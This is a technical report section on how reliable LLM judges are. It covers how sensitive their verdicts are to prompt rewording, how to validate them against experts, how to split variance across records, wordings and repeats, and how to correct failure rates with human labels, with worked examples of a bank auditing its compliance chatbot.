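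The two results are compatible because the models differ in age, and replacing a phrase with a synonym is a milder change than making a whole description sound hesitant. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) compared positively and negatively framed questions about the same clinical trials. Across 6,614 pairs of questions and eight models, framing influenced the answers even though the evidence was identical. A leading question is a different request from a neutral one, so this is closer to adversarial phrasing than to a rewrite that preserves meaning. Framing could also influence the bank's judge if someone changed "Does the answer contain a warning?" to "The answer contains a warning, doesn't it?"

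### Law: reworded questions and silent rubrics

US courts often interpret a contract by asking how ordinary speakers would understand its words. In one insurance dispute, federal judge Kevin Newsom asked LLMs what "landscaping" means and argued that their vast training data could make them useful for such questions. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested that idea by asking 15 models whether the loss was covered in each of 138 hypothetical insurance disputes, using nine forms of the question. The model gave the same judgment under all nine forms in only 9 of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs.

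That headline number overstates the problem for current models. The 15 models tested include GPT-2, from 2019, and several that were never trained to follow instructions. Some question forms also confuse people, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is *not* covered. A model that favours "yes" would contradict itself on such questions even if its judgment of the dispute stayed the same. GPT-4, one of the strongest models tested, gave the same judgment under at least eight of the nine forms in 68 of the 138 disputes. Even without the four most troublesome forms, however, judgments were unanimous on only a third of items across all models.

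The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 people. GPT-4 matched the majority view in 83% of disputes when the researchers fitted the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" to the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority view in 61%.

The legal scholars Hoffman and Arbel defend the use of LLMs by arguing that a tool need not be perfectly accurate, only harder to misuse than the alternatives. Purushothama and colleagues respond that a lawyer can keep rewording the question until the model gives a helpful answer. Their study does not establish which tool is easier to misuse, because lawyers can also choose among dictionaries and the study did not measure how much that choice changes the outcome. It does show that a court relying on one prompt has little idea what answer another prompt would have produced.

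These models were interpreting contracts themselves. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, the source of the earlier figures on repeat agreement, tested LLMs as judges. Three Thai examiners and 26 LLMs graded the same 15 exam answers, using the same regulation and model solution. On the ten answers to two of the questions, a panel of three leading LLMs was as consistent as the examiners, with both scoring 0.75 on a chance-corrected scale.

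The examiners disagreed on the third question. Three candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code, and the grading regulation does not cover that omission. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave between 6 and 8. Of the 26 LLMs, 22 gave marks in or near the 6 to 8 range, and none graded as strictly as the first examiner.

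Three answers and one strict examiner are thin evidence that LLMs systematically miss minority views. Some of the scores classed as near the majority also fall between the two readings. For one answer, the leading judges gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5, while the majority examiners gave 7 and 8. The finding still shows a risk in choosing a judge by its agreement with a panel of experts. If the rubric doesn't cover a point, that method tends to select a judge that follows the majority, even though nobody has decided that the majority is right. The Bar Council could remove the ambiguity by stating how many marks to deduct for a missing citation.

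### Finance: few comparisons with experts

The finance studies offer more advice than measurements. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) covers the use of LLM judges to assess investment rationales, the written arguments for buying or selling an asset, when the returns may not be known for a long time. It warns that judges tend to reward long, confident rationales that resemble a professional memo, whether or not the reasoning is sound. It proposes a procedure that can withhold a ranking when the judge is too unstable or the result depends on which family of models did the judging.

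*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compared LLM judges with eight finance experts, who rated AI-written investment reports for qualities such as coherence and analytical depth. At least two experts rated each report. GPT-5 agreed with the experts more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did, and the researchers adopted it as their main judge. They measured agreement by how often the judge and the experts ranked pairs of reports the same way. A judge that scored every report two points too high could still do well on this measure, so the result supports using the judge to rank reports but not to decide whether a report meets a pass mark.

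*LLM Output Drift* (2025) studies models that answer questions in financial workflows and compares providers. Its public files include 480 run records and a test set of US company reports. Drift in such answers would affect the bank's chatbot, but we can't infer from it how consistent or accurate a judge of those answers would be. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends calibrating judges in high-risk financial uses against human-rated examples and having specialists recheck them periodically.

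### Public administration and health evidence reviews

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark to help German public bodies choose a model. Its judge, GPT-4o Mini, scored 200 outputs per task ten times at temperature zero. The average scores were steady, with 95% intervals between 0.009 and 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. These intervals are narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but they are about as wide as the typical score difference between neighbours in the ranking.

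When Dalerci and colleagues added judges from Meta and Mistral, scores for the same output varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.42 to 0.68, depending on the criterion. GPT-4o Mini gave 90% of the outputs the lowest score for faithfulness to the source, because it required explicit support where another judge accepted a reasonable inference. The researchers suggest that a strict judge may suit public administration. No experts scored these outputs, so the comparison does not establish which judge was right. All three models are also now old.

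They also varied the prompt given to 15 of the evaluated models for summarising EU legal documents. Models moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking, though the top and bottom groups stayed separate. One of the three prompts asked for four specific sections and another was very general, so the models were not all answering the same request.

Evaluations of LLMs for health evidence reviews often omit the information needed to repeat them. Dhas and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility, Auditability, and the Prompt Dependency Problem*, examined 30 evaluations of general-purpose LLMs cited by RAISE, a set of papers on using AI in such reviews. Twenty-three compared the model with a human reference, but only 7 reported settings such as temperature, 10 tested repeated runs and 8 shared their code and data. The paper is a conference abstract by employees of MadeAi, a company in this market.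 It assessed reporting, so it does not show that the evaluations' results were unstable.

### Running the check on the organisation's own cases

Published results cannot tell the bank whether its own judge applies its own policy correctly. A local check needs a few hundred records and some of its compliance officers' time:

1. The team draws 100 stored answers at random and adds 100 that are borderline or likely to fail, including records whose verdict changed when it repeated or reworded the request. It must not sample only from the judge's FAILs, because that would hide every wrong pass.
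2. At least two experts who did not write the judge's prompt decide each case separately. They use the same rubric as the judge and do not see its verdicts.
3. The team calculates how often the experts agree before they discuss anything.
4. The experts then discuss the cases on which they differ, or ask a third person to decide. If the rubric gives no answer, its owner adds a rule.
5. The team compares the judge with each expert, and counts wrong passes and wrong fails separately.

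The experts' own disagreement shows what the judge can reasonably achieve. Suppose the bank gets these results for 200 answers:

| First and second rater | Both fail | Only the first fails | Only the second fails | Both pass | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A and expert B | 56 | 10 | 8 | 126 | 91% |
| Expert A and the judge | 50 | 16 | 2 | 132 | 91% |
| Expert B and the judge | 49 | 15 | 3 | 133 | 91% |

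The judge agrees with each expert exactly as often as the experts agree with each other. But the experts' disagreements go both ways, while nearly all of the judge's are over answers that it passed and an expert failed. If the judge also passed 8 of the 56 answers that both experts failed, it missed 14% of the clear failures, with an interval from about 7% to 26%. Since each missed failure costs £500 by the earlier figure, the bank should base its limit on that 14% rather than on the 91%. The team chose half the sample for its difficulty, so it should report the random half separately before estimating how the judge performs in ordinary use.

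*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compares an LLM judge's ratings with those of a senior ophthalmologist and a resident on a sample of 640 answers to questions about eye conditions. The table gives the kappas for the raters' agreement.

| Criterion | Judge and senior | Judge and resident | Senior and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Empathy | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
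| Completeness | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The judge agreed with each doctor on accuracy and empathy more than the doctors agreed with each other, but it did worse on completeness. Averaging the three criteria would have hidden the need for a person to grade completeness.

One expert is not enough to validate an LLM judge. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians classified 30 patient descriptions, and their kappas with the agreed answer ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. Comparing a judge with only the weakest clinician would have shown almost nothing about the judge. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared three older models with one legal expert on material from ten cases, so where they disagreed, either the model or the expert could have been wrong.

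The result also depends on how the team combines the experts' decisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement between judges and experts of 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. If a match with any expert counts, each added expert makes the test easier, so the team should choose how to combine the decisions before it sees the judge's results.

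A second LLM would cost less than a second expert, but models tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the LLM verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. The automated judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven collections that used rating scales, mainly essays and dialogues. The researchers note that the human labelers may have followed unstated conventions, which would explain part of the difference.

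The experts' decisions also help explain the unstable verdicts from the earlier tests. If the judge gives inconsistent verdicts on answers that the experts also disagree about, the bank should clarify its policy. If the experts agree about those answers, the problem is with the judge or its instructions. Once the expert decisions exist, the team can test a reworded prompt or a new judge on the same records with little extra work. It should set some of the records aside while it adjusts the prompt, because a prompt tuned on all 200 would probably perform better on those records than on new ones.

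## Working out how far the reported result can be trusted

The bank's board sees the chatbot's failure rate, its rank among the alternatives, and whether it meets a limit, but not the individual verdicts. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the failure rate, but a shift in strictness changes it. Whether that change affects the chatbot's rank or whether it passes depends on how close its failure rate is to those of the alternatives or to the limit. A one-point shift won't change the outcome if the limit is ten points away, but it can if the limit is half a point away.

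### A steady total with unsteady outcomes

Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 difficult coding and maths prompts on which a judge compares two models' answers. Yorke kept the answers of GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini fixed and had a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 judge them at temperature zero under eight sets of instructions. Yorke did all the runs on one day in October 2026. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the average of the two results counted as a win, a tie or a loss. The table shows the default instructions and the three versions that each changed one element.

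| Compared with the default instructions | Change in score (out of 100) | Outcomes that changed | Excess over unchanged reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same instructions, run again | About 1 point | 21.2% | – |
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Ask for the verdict alone | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

Between the first two default runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini, so the changes nearly cancelled. When the judge gave only a verdict, however, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes and the score fell by 4.09 points. That version also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so it was more than a rewording. It was much steadier than the default, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun. A team that chose its instructions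 by repeat agreement alone would have preferred this version without noticing the extra ties.

Several competitors scored within about two points of GPT-4.1 mini, so even a one-point difference affected its rank. It ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in the three unchanged default runs.

The 21.2% is high partly because Yorke chose two models with nearly equal results and combined two verdicts into each outcome. Where the judge had rated the answers exactly equal, 43% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% where it had clearly favored one.

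### Twelve prompts and six models

Wording can also make a judge much stricter. HarmBench is a set of 400 requests for harmful content, and its usual result is the share of a model's replies that a judge labels harmful. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' replies using twelve prompts with the same definition of harm. The prompts asked for either a claim-by-claim or an overall assessment, with or without an expert persona for the judge, and each of these four combinations had three wordings.

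| Model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Most of the range for DeepSeek came from wording alone, since three versions of one combination gave rates up to 20.1 points apart. Zhang ran each prompt once, but random variation between runs could hardly move a rate based on 400 replies that far. A conventional 95% interval would run from about 10% to 17% under the most lenient prompt and from 33% to 42% under the strictest, so two evaluators using these different prompts could publish precise-looking results that contradict each other.

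DeepSeek had the highest rate under all twelve prompts, so its last place in the safety ranking is secure. MiniMax's first place is open to doubt, although Zhang also calls it stable. In about half of the paper's resampled sets of requests, whether MiniMax or GPT-4.1 ranked as safer depended on the prompt. The same was true of GLM-5 and Sonnet in 84% of the sets. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) likewise reports that rewording a judge's prompt can reverse the order of two models.

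Nobody labelled the replies by hand, so the study cannot establish whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the true harmful rate. Zhang concludes that such benchmarks are under-specified, not that they are inaccurate. The harmful rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. This suggests that the prompts leave open whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful, which a written rule could settle but averaging the twelve prompts would not.

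### Separating records, wordings and repeats

To see how much each source contributes, an evaluator can divide the variance of the failure rate into four parts. With *n* records, *w* wordings and *k* runs of each wording:

variance of the rate = V(record) / n + V(wording) / w + V(record × wording) / (n × w) + V(repeat) / (n × w × k)

V(record) reflects real differences between answers, and V(wording) reflects how much stricter some wordings are overall than others. V(record × wording) reflects changes that a wording causes on particular records, and V(repeat) is the judge's noise on identical requests. Statisticians call this approach generalizability theory.

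The wording term does not contain *n*, so testing more records does not reduce it. Messing showed how this affects confidence intervals using data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. With 100 comparisons, ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording covered the average over three judges and five wordings reasonably well. With 2,000 comparisons, they covered it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording.

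An evaluator can estimate only the parts that the design allows to vary:

| Design | What it can estimate | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | The failure rate under that wording | Differences between records from repeat noise |
| One wording, several runs | Differences between records, and repeat noise | Anything about wording |
| Several wordings, one run each | Roughly how much strictness varies | Wording effects on particular records from repeat noise |
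| Several wordings, several runs each, same records | All four parts | – |
| Different records for each wording | The overall failure rate | A stricter wording from a harder set of records |

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* warns that studies with one sample per prompt may overestimate the effect of prompts because they can't separate it from variation between runs. Feng and colleagues tested their own method by giving a judge byte-identical requests under different hidden labels and treating each label as a different wording. With two runs per label, the uncorrected calculation found a wording effect of 0.041 where none existed. Their correction, which compares separate runs of the same request, brought the estimate to −0.005.

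Repeating one wording usually improves reliability less than spreading the calls over several prompts and models. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) uses simulated data to calculate the share of variance in scores that reflects real differences between texts. That share is 0.74 with one call per text, 0.78 with five calls using the same prompt and model, and 0.88 with four calls spread over two prompts and two models. Because the data are simulated, a team would need a pilot to find the best way to divide its own calls.

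Messing's real safety data do not clearly contradict the HarmBench result, although wording alone explained less than 0.5% of the variance. Another 12.4% came from wordings that affected the three judges differently. These effects partly cancel across a panel, but a bank that uses a single judge is fully exposed to them. Most of Messing's items were also clearly safe, so a stricter wording could change little.

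### An audit against a 5% limit

In a hypothetical audit, a bank's chatbot may break the bank's policy in at most 5% of its answers. The auditor draws 400 stored answers at random and writes five versions of the judge's instructions, which compliance officers certify as equivalent. The judge grades each answer five times with each version, for a total of 10,000 calls.

| Wording | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
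|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| Against the limit | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Three wordings pass the chatbot and two fail it. The auditor calculates the uncertainty as follows:

1. The standard error from the choice of records is √(0.048 × 0.952 / 400), or about 1.07 points.
2. The standard deviation of the five rates is about 1.01 points.
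3. For a single wording drawn at random, the standard error is √(1.07² + 1.01²), or about 1.47 points.
4. For the average of five, it is √(1.07² + 1.01² / 5), or about 1.16 points.

The 95% interval around the mean therefore runs from about 2.5% to 7.1%, so the audit doesn't show whether the chatbot meets the 5% limit. With this design, the auditor could be 95% confident that the rate is below 5% only if the mean were about 3.3% or lower. If the true rate is 4.8%, the auditor would need about 70 wordings to show that it is below the limit, and with five wordings no number of records would be enough.

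The interval changes if the auditor limits the claim to these 400 answers, as NIST's *New Report* on NIST AI 800-3 explains. The standard error then excludes the 1.07 points and is about 0.45. Allowing for the small number of wordings, the interval is still 3.5% to 6.1%.

These figures assume that the answers are independent. Ten answers from one customer's conversation would count for less than ten from different customers. The spread between wordings also includes repeat noise. If 2% of verdicts change on identical requests and rewording adds 2 points, then about 0.3 of the 1.02 squared points in step 2 come from repeat noise and flips on particular records. Step 1 already includes both, so they are counted twice, and the 1.47 should be nearer 1.4.

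A bigger problem is that five wordings are too few to estimate the variation between wordings precisely. If the rates follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 points.

Before the audit, the bank could decide to accept any mean below 5%, or to require the whole interval to lie below 5%. The stricter rule suits a policy where a wrong pass is far worse than a wrong fail. The wordings also have to be fixed in advance, because a supplier could otherwise try all five and report only the 3.8% from A. Messing uses Chatbot Arena data to estimate the gain from similar selection. A developer that submits 27 variants of a model and publishes the best gains about 56 points on the Elo rating scale when the evaluation uses one judge and one wording. With three judges and five wordings, the gain falls to 32 points.

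### Whether wordings can count as a random sample

Steps 3 and 4 treat the five instructions as a random draw from all fair ways of stating the policy. Messing defends this on the grounds that evaluators want a conclusion about all the prompts they might have used. The argument has a long history in psychology, where Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Researchers who test a few particular words or sentences, and then generalise to language as a whole, risk mistaking a peculiarity of their sample for a general result. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies this argument to language models.

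Nobody has a complete list of fair wordings to sample from. One person's five paraphrases will probably resemble each other more than they resemble an outside auditor's, which makes the spread look too small. Including a wording that changes the policy makes the spread look too large. Some studies use the idea of a sample even more loosely. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting methods, including one that asks the model to reason step by step, as samples from a wider set of common strategies. But somebody selected those methods, and they differ in more than wording.

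Kishore says that deciding which prompts are admissible is a substantive decision and recommends six to ten checked paraphrases. Three are too few. In Zhu's simulations in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), the estimated wording variance averaged 0.177, close to the true value, but its standard deviation between studies was 0.183, so a single study could easily have found almost no effect or twice the real one.

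The random-sample calculation is still better than leaving out the wording term, which assumes it is zero. The auditor could make the calculation more credible by asking several people to write an instruction from the policy alone, without seeing each other's versions. The report should also give all five rates, so that a reader who rejects the sampling assumption can still see that they range from 3.8% to 6.4%. If the bank's procedure requires wording D exactly, the result is 4.2%, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point from the records.

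### Correcting the failure rate with human labels

The audit estimates how many answers the judge would fail, which may differ from how many break the policy. The bank can correct for this if experts label some of the answers. Let θ be the true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that the judge catches and *f* the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly fails. The judge's failure rate is then:

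p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The formula works only if *s* is greater than *f*, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes as the judge doing better than random guessing.

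For example, experts label 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find 40 failures. The judge catches 32 of them (s = 80%) and wrongly marks 16 of the other 960 answers as failures (f = 1.7%). It then marks 4.8% of another 10,000 answers as failures. The corrected failure rate is (4.8 − 1.7) / (80 − 1.7), or 4.0%. The judge overstates the rate even though it misses a fifth of the failures, because there are so many acceptable answers that wrongly failing 1.7% of them adds more failures than it misses.

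The corrected rate has its own uncertainty. With *n* judged answers and, among the labelled ones, *m₁* failures and *m₀* acceptable answers, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as:

[p(1 − p) / n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f) / m₀ + θ² s(1 − s) / m₁] / (s − f)²

In the example, the standard error is 0.66 points. The experts' 1,000 labels alone would have given 4.0% with a standard error of 0.62, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts added no precision. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges would have improved on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini did improve on them on an easier benchmark. The correction helps when the judge is very accurate, and when failures are rare the judge needs an especially low false-alarm rate.

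Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same data. It starts from the experts' failure rate and adjusts it for the difference between the judge's rates on the two sets:

estimate = experts' rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on all other answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts'. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so the estimate is almost the same as the experts' own figure. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025), which applies the method to financial due diligence, notes that without this weight a poor judge can make the interval wider than it would be with human labels alone. In the bank's example, the best weight is about 0.6, and the standard error falls to 0.45 points.

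The two methods fail in different circumstances. Lee and colleagues show that the 1978 formula still works if failures are more common among the labelled answers than elsewhere, provided that *s* and *f* stay the same. Ordinary prediction-powered inference does not work in that case. But *s* and *f* change if the labelled answers are unusually hard, so the bank should not take them from the expert check described earlier, half of which consisted of borderline or likely failures. Even careful studies have to assume that error rates carry over from the labelled cases to the rest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, so the assumption is untested for those comparisons.

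Reusing *s* and *f* for a different chatbot is especially risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
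| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made an already wrong estimate less accurate, and no method produced an estimate close to the correct value with a usefully narrow interval. Fiedler recommends reporting *s* − *f* for each model and the difference between the two values. Here, *s* − *f* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a difference large enough to make a shared correction unreliable. A bank that updates its chatbot should therefore label answers from the new version before claiming an improvement.

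Human labels also help reconcile the results from different wordings. If the judge assesses the labelled answers under all five wordings, each wording gets its own *s* and *f*, and all five corrected rates estimate the same quantity. A strict wording with many false alarms gets a larger downward correction. The auditor should choose the number of labels in advance. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the usual interval is valid only for one sample size fixed beforehand. An auditor who keeps labelling until the result drops below 5% will eventually pass too many chatbots.

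### Reliability scores that describe the test set

Expert labels are expensive, so teams may be tempted to use reliability statistics from educational testing that don't require them. Zhu tested three of these statistics by having Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers so that the correct marks were known.

The Kuder-Richardson coefficient measures how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it. Here it was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct marks, even though the judge had wrongly credited 10.4% of the missing points. The coefficient therefore gave no information about the judge's accuracy. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. A supplier could raise it by adding some very poor answers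 to the test set.

The other two statistics, the dependability index and Livingston-Lewis accuracy, are calculated as if the ten checklist points were a sample from a longer list, so they include the choice of points as a source of error. They are easily mistaken for the probability that a pass or fail decision is correct. With a pass mark of five points, the judge's decisions were right 92.8% of the time, but its dependability index was 0.60 and its Livingston-Lewis accuracy was 0.81. Perfect marking scored lower on both, at 0.54 and 0.78. Including this source of error makes sense for an exam board that writes a new paper every year, but the bank wants to know whether the judge applied this checklist correctly.

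Evaluators cannot separate a judge's errors from the properties of the answers if they use only one judge and one prompt, because neither varies. Varying the prompt helps, but the spread of the answers still affects the resulting reliability coefficient. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) varies the prompt and treats low reliability as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that the same model could fall below the paper's 0.7 threshold on similar answers and exceed it on varied ones. A team that has some correct labels can check any such coefficient by calculating it for those labels too. If the two values are close, the coefficient is weak evidence about the judge.

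### How far to trust a single verdict

The employer that screens CVs allows at most 0.5% of verdicts to change after a rewording. If it tests the judge on 50 CVs under both wordings and no verdict flips, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, it needs 598 CVs without a flip, because 0.995⁵⁹⁸ is just under 0.05. If one verdict flips, it needs about 950 CVs, and if two flip, about 1,260. The employer should plan for these larger numbers, because even a judge with a true rate of 0.25%, half the limit, would have no flips in 598 CVs only 22% of the time.

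The labelled sample shows how often a verdict is wrong. In the bank's example, the judge passed 952 of the 1,000 labelled answers, including 8 real failures, so a PASS is wrong about 0.8% of the time. That is below the 2% at which the bank's costs justified a human review. A FAIL is wrong a third of the time, since 16 of the 48 failed answers were acceptable. These rates are averages over easy and hard answers, and the risk is much higher than 0.8% for a borderline answer that passes in three runs out of five.

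In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) estimate the risk for each item without human labels. Several judges choose between two answers, and a statistical model predicts each judge's probabilities from those of the others. An item gets a high risk score if the judges disagree, if a judge's confidence does not match the prediction, or if swapping the answers or changing the rubric has a large effect.

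| Benchmark | Majority verdicts that were wrong, all items | Majority verdicts that were wrong, lower-risk half |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% |

The score is useful for deciding which items a person should read first, but it does not make the rest safe to accept. Even in the lower-risk half, between 6% and 20% of the verdicts were wrong. A whole panel can share a mistake, so an employer that uses such a score should also have a recruiter read a random sample of the CVs marked low-risk.

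## Making verdicts less dependent on wording

In the audit against the 5% limit, five fair wordings gave failure rates from 3.8% to 6.4%. Judging more records would not have narrowed that range, but changing the judge's task can. It is easiest to try the changes roughly in order of effort, starting with the least, and the team should rerun its repetition and rewording tests after each one. Batch-invariant inference is not one of these changes, because it removes noise on identical requests without affecting how the judge interprets its instructions. Defences against manipulation address a separate problem.

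### Moving countable checks to code

LLM judges miscount words, so Shergadwala recommends using code for every check with a definite answer. At the bank, a script could check that an answer stays within the length limit, contains the fund's reference number and has a valid format. Writing the script takes a few hours, and the judge's instructions no longer affect those checks.

Code is a poor way to check the investment warning itself. A script that searched for "you may get back less than you invest" would fail every correct paraphrase and pass "it is a myth that you may get back less than you invest". The bank could instead require the chatbot to end every answer about returns with one approved sentence, which a script could find. That would change the policy as well as the test, so the compliance department would have to agree.

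Code can also help with conditional rules. Shergadwala left out rules of the form "if X, do Y", because a judge that finds Y missing cannot determine whether X applied. For example, the bank's policy might require an extra warning for customers over 75, but the chatbot's answer would not show the customer's age. A script could look up the age and send the judge only the records of customers over 75.

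### Splitting a broad criterion

A judge asked "Is this answer compliant?" has to combine several requirements into one label, and rewording the question may change how much weight each gets. Malaquias et al. (2026), in *Prosa*, argue that such overall scoring limits reproducibility, and they cite earlier work in which splitting coarse criteria into pass-or-fail ones made judges more accurate. *RubricBench* (2026) calls for two to ten yes-or-no questions, each covering a single constraint and written by people who haven't seen the answers to be judged.

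Whether splitting helps depends partly on what gets split. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested judges that decided whether a reference supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. On ASQA, a set of questions with several correct answers, the partly supported answers contained only half of the reference's content. Judges that listed the answer's claims and checked each one were 7 to 16 percentage points less accurate than judges with a single overall rubric. An incomplete answer can be right in every claim it makes, so checking those claims does not reveal what is missing. Judges that listed the reference's claims and checked whether the answer covered them were 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than those with the overall rubric, and used about 28% more tokens.

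That advantage depends on whether an incomplete answer counts as correct. Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine that were correct but incomplete. Under these looser labels, checking the answer's own claims came first for all three judges and checking the reference's claims came last, though only by three or four answers. The bank's policy penalises omissions, so the bank should split the policy into required elements and check the answer for each.

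Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) also report mixed results in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. They compared a checklist method with direct scoring, using four judges on four collections of texts. The checklist scores agreed better with people's judgments in 9 of the 16 combinations, but did worse with every judge on essays by learners of English. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges found more errors in research agents' work when assessing it in pieces, while explicit rubric dimensions mostly helped the stronger judges.

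Splitting a broad question into narrower ones can even make the final verdict less steady. If an answer must meet five requirements and the judge's reply on each has an independent 1% chance of changing between runs, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one reply changes. If the answer normally meets all five, any such change reverses the verdict. The narrower questions therefore have to be much steadier than the broad one they replace.

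### Narrowing the scale

Merging five grades into two more than halved the effect of rewording on coherence ratings in *JudgeSense*. The numbers on the scale also matter. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 people and six models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions, so all three scales allowed equally fine distinctions. Overall, the models agreed most with people on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, although the best scale varied between benchmarks. On open-ended tasks, a model's scores on one scale often didn't match its scores on another, even after conversion. A bank that switches from a 0–5 to a 0–10 scale therefore can't simply double its old scores. The study did not test pass/fail verdicts.

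A scale with fewer grades carries less information. Five equally common grades carry about 2.3 bits per answer, while a pass/fail verdict carries at most 1 bit, or 0.47 at a 90% pass rate. If an update to the chatbot turned clear warnings into vague ones that barely passed, the average grade would fall but the failure rate would stay at 10%. Verdicts on answers near the pass mark would still flip, and each flip would now reverse the decision. The bank could use pass/fail verdicts for decisions and grade a small sample on a finer scale to detect gradual decline.

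### Locking the rubric

Hong and colleagues' own method, RULERS, turns a rubric into a fixed specification:

1. A language model converts the rubric into a checklist of 20 items with score descriptions and rules of evidence. The software stores this with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text, and uses it unchanged for every item.
2. The judge marks each checklist item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and quotes the supporting text. The software checks that the quotes really occur there.
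3. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the results into a final score, which corrects for a judge that is stricter or more lenient than people.

The table shows how closely scores from GPT-4o-mini, an old model, agree with people's scores, measured by a kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. The middle column shows the results of applying only step 3 to ordinary scores.

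| Texts | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, calibrated | RULERS | Tokens used, relative to direct scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 3.4 times |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 2.2 times |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Text generated from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 3.8 times |

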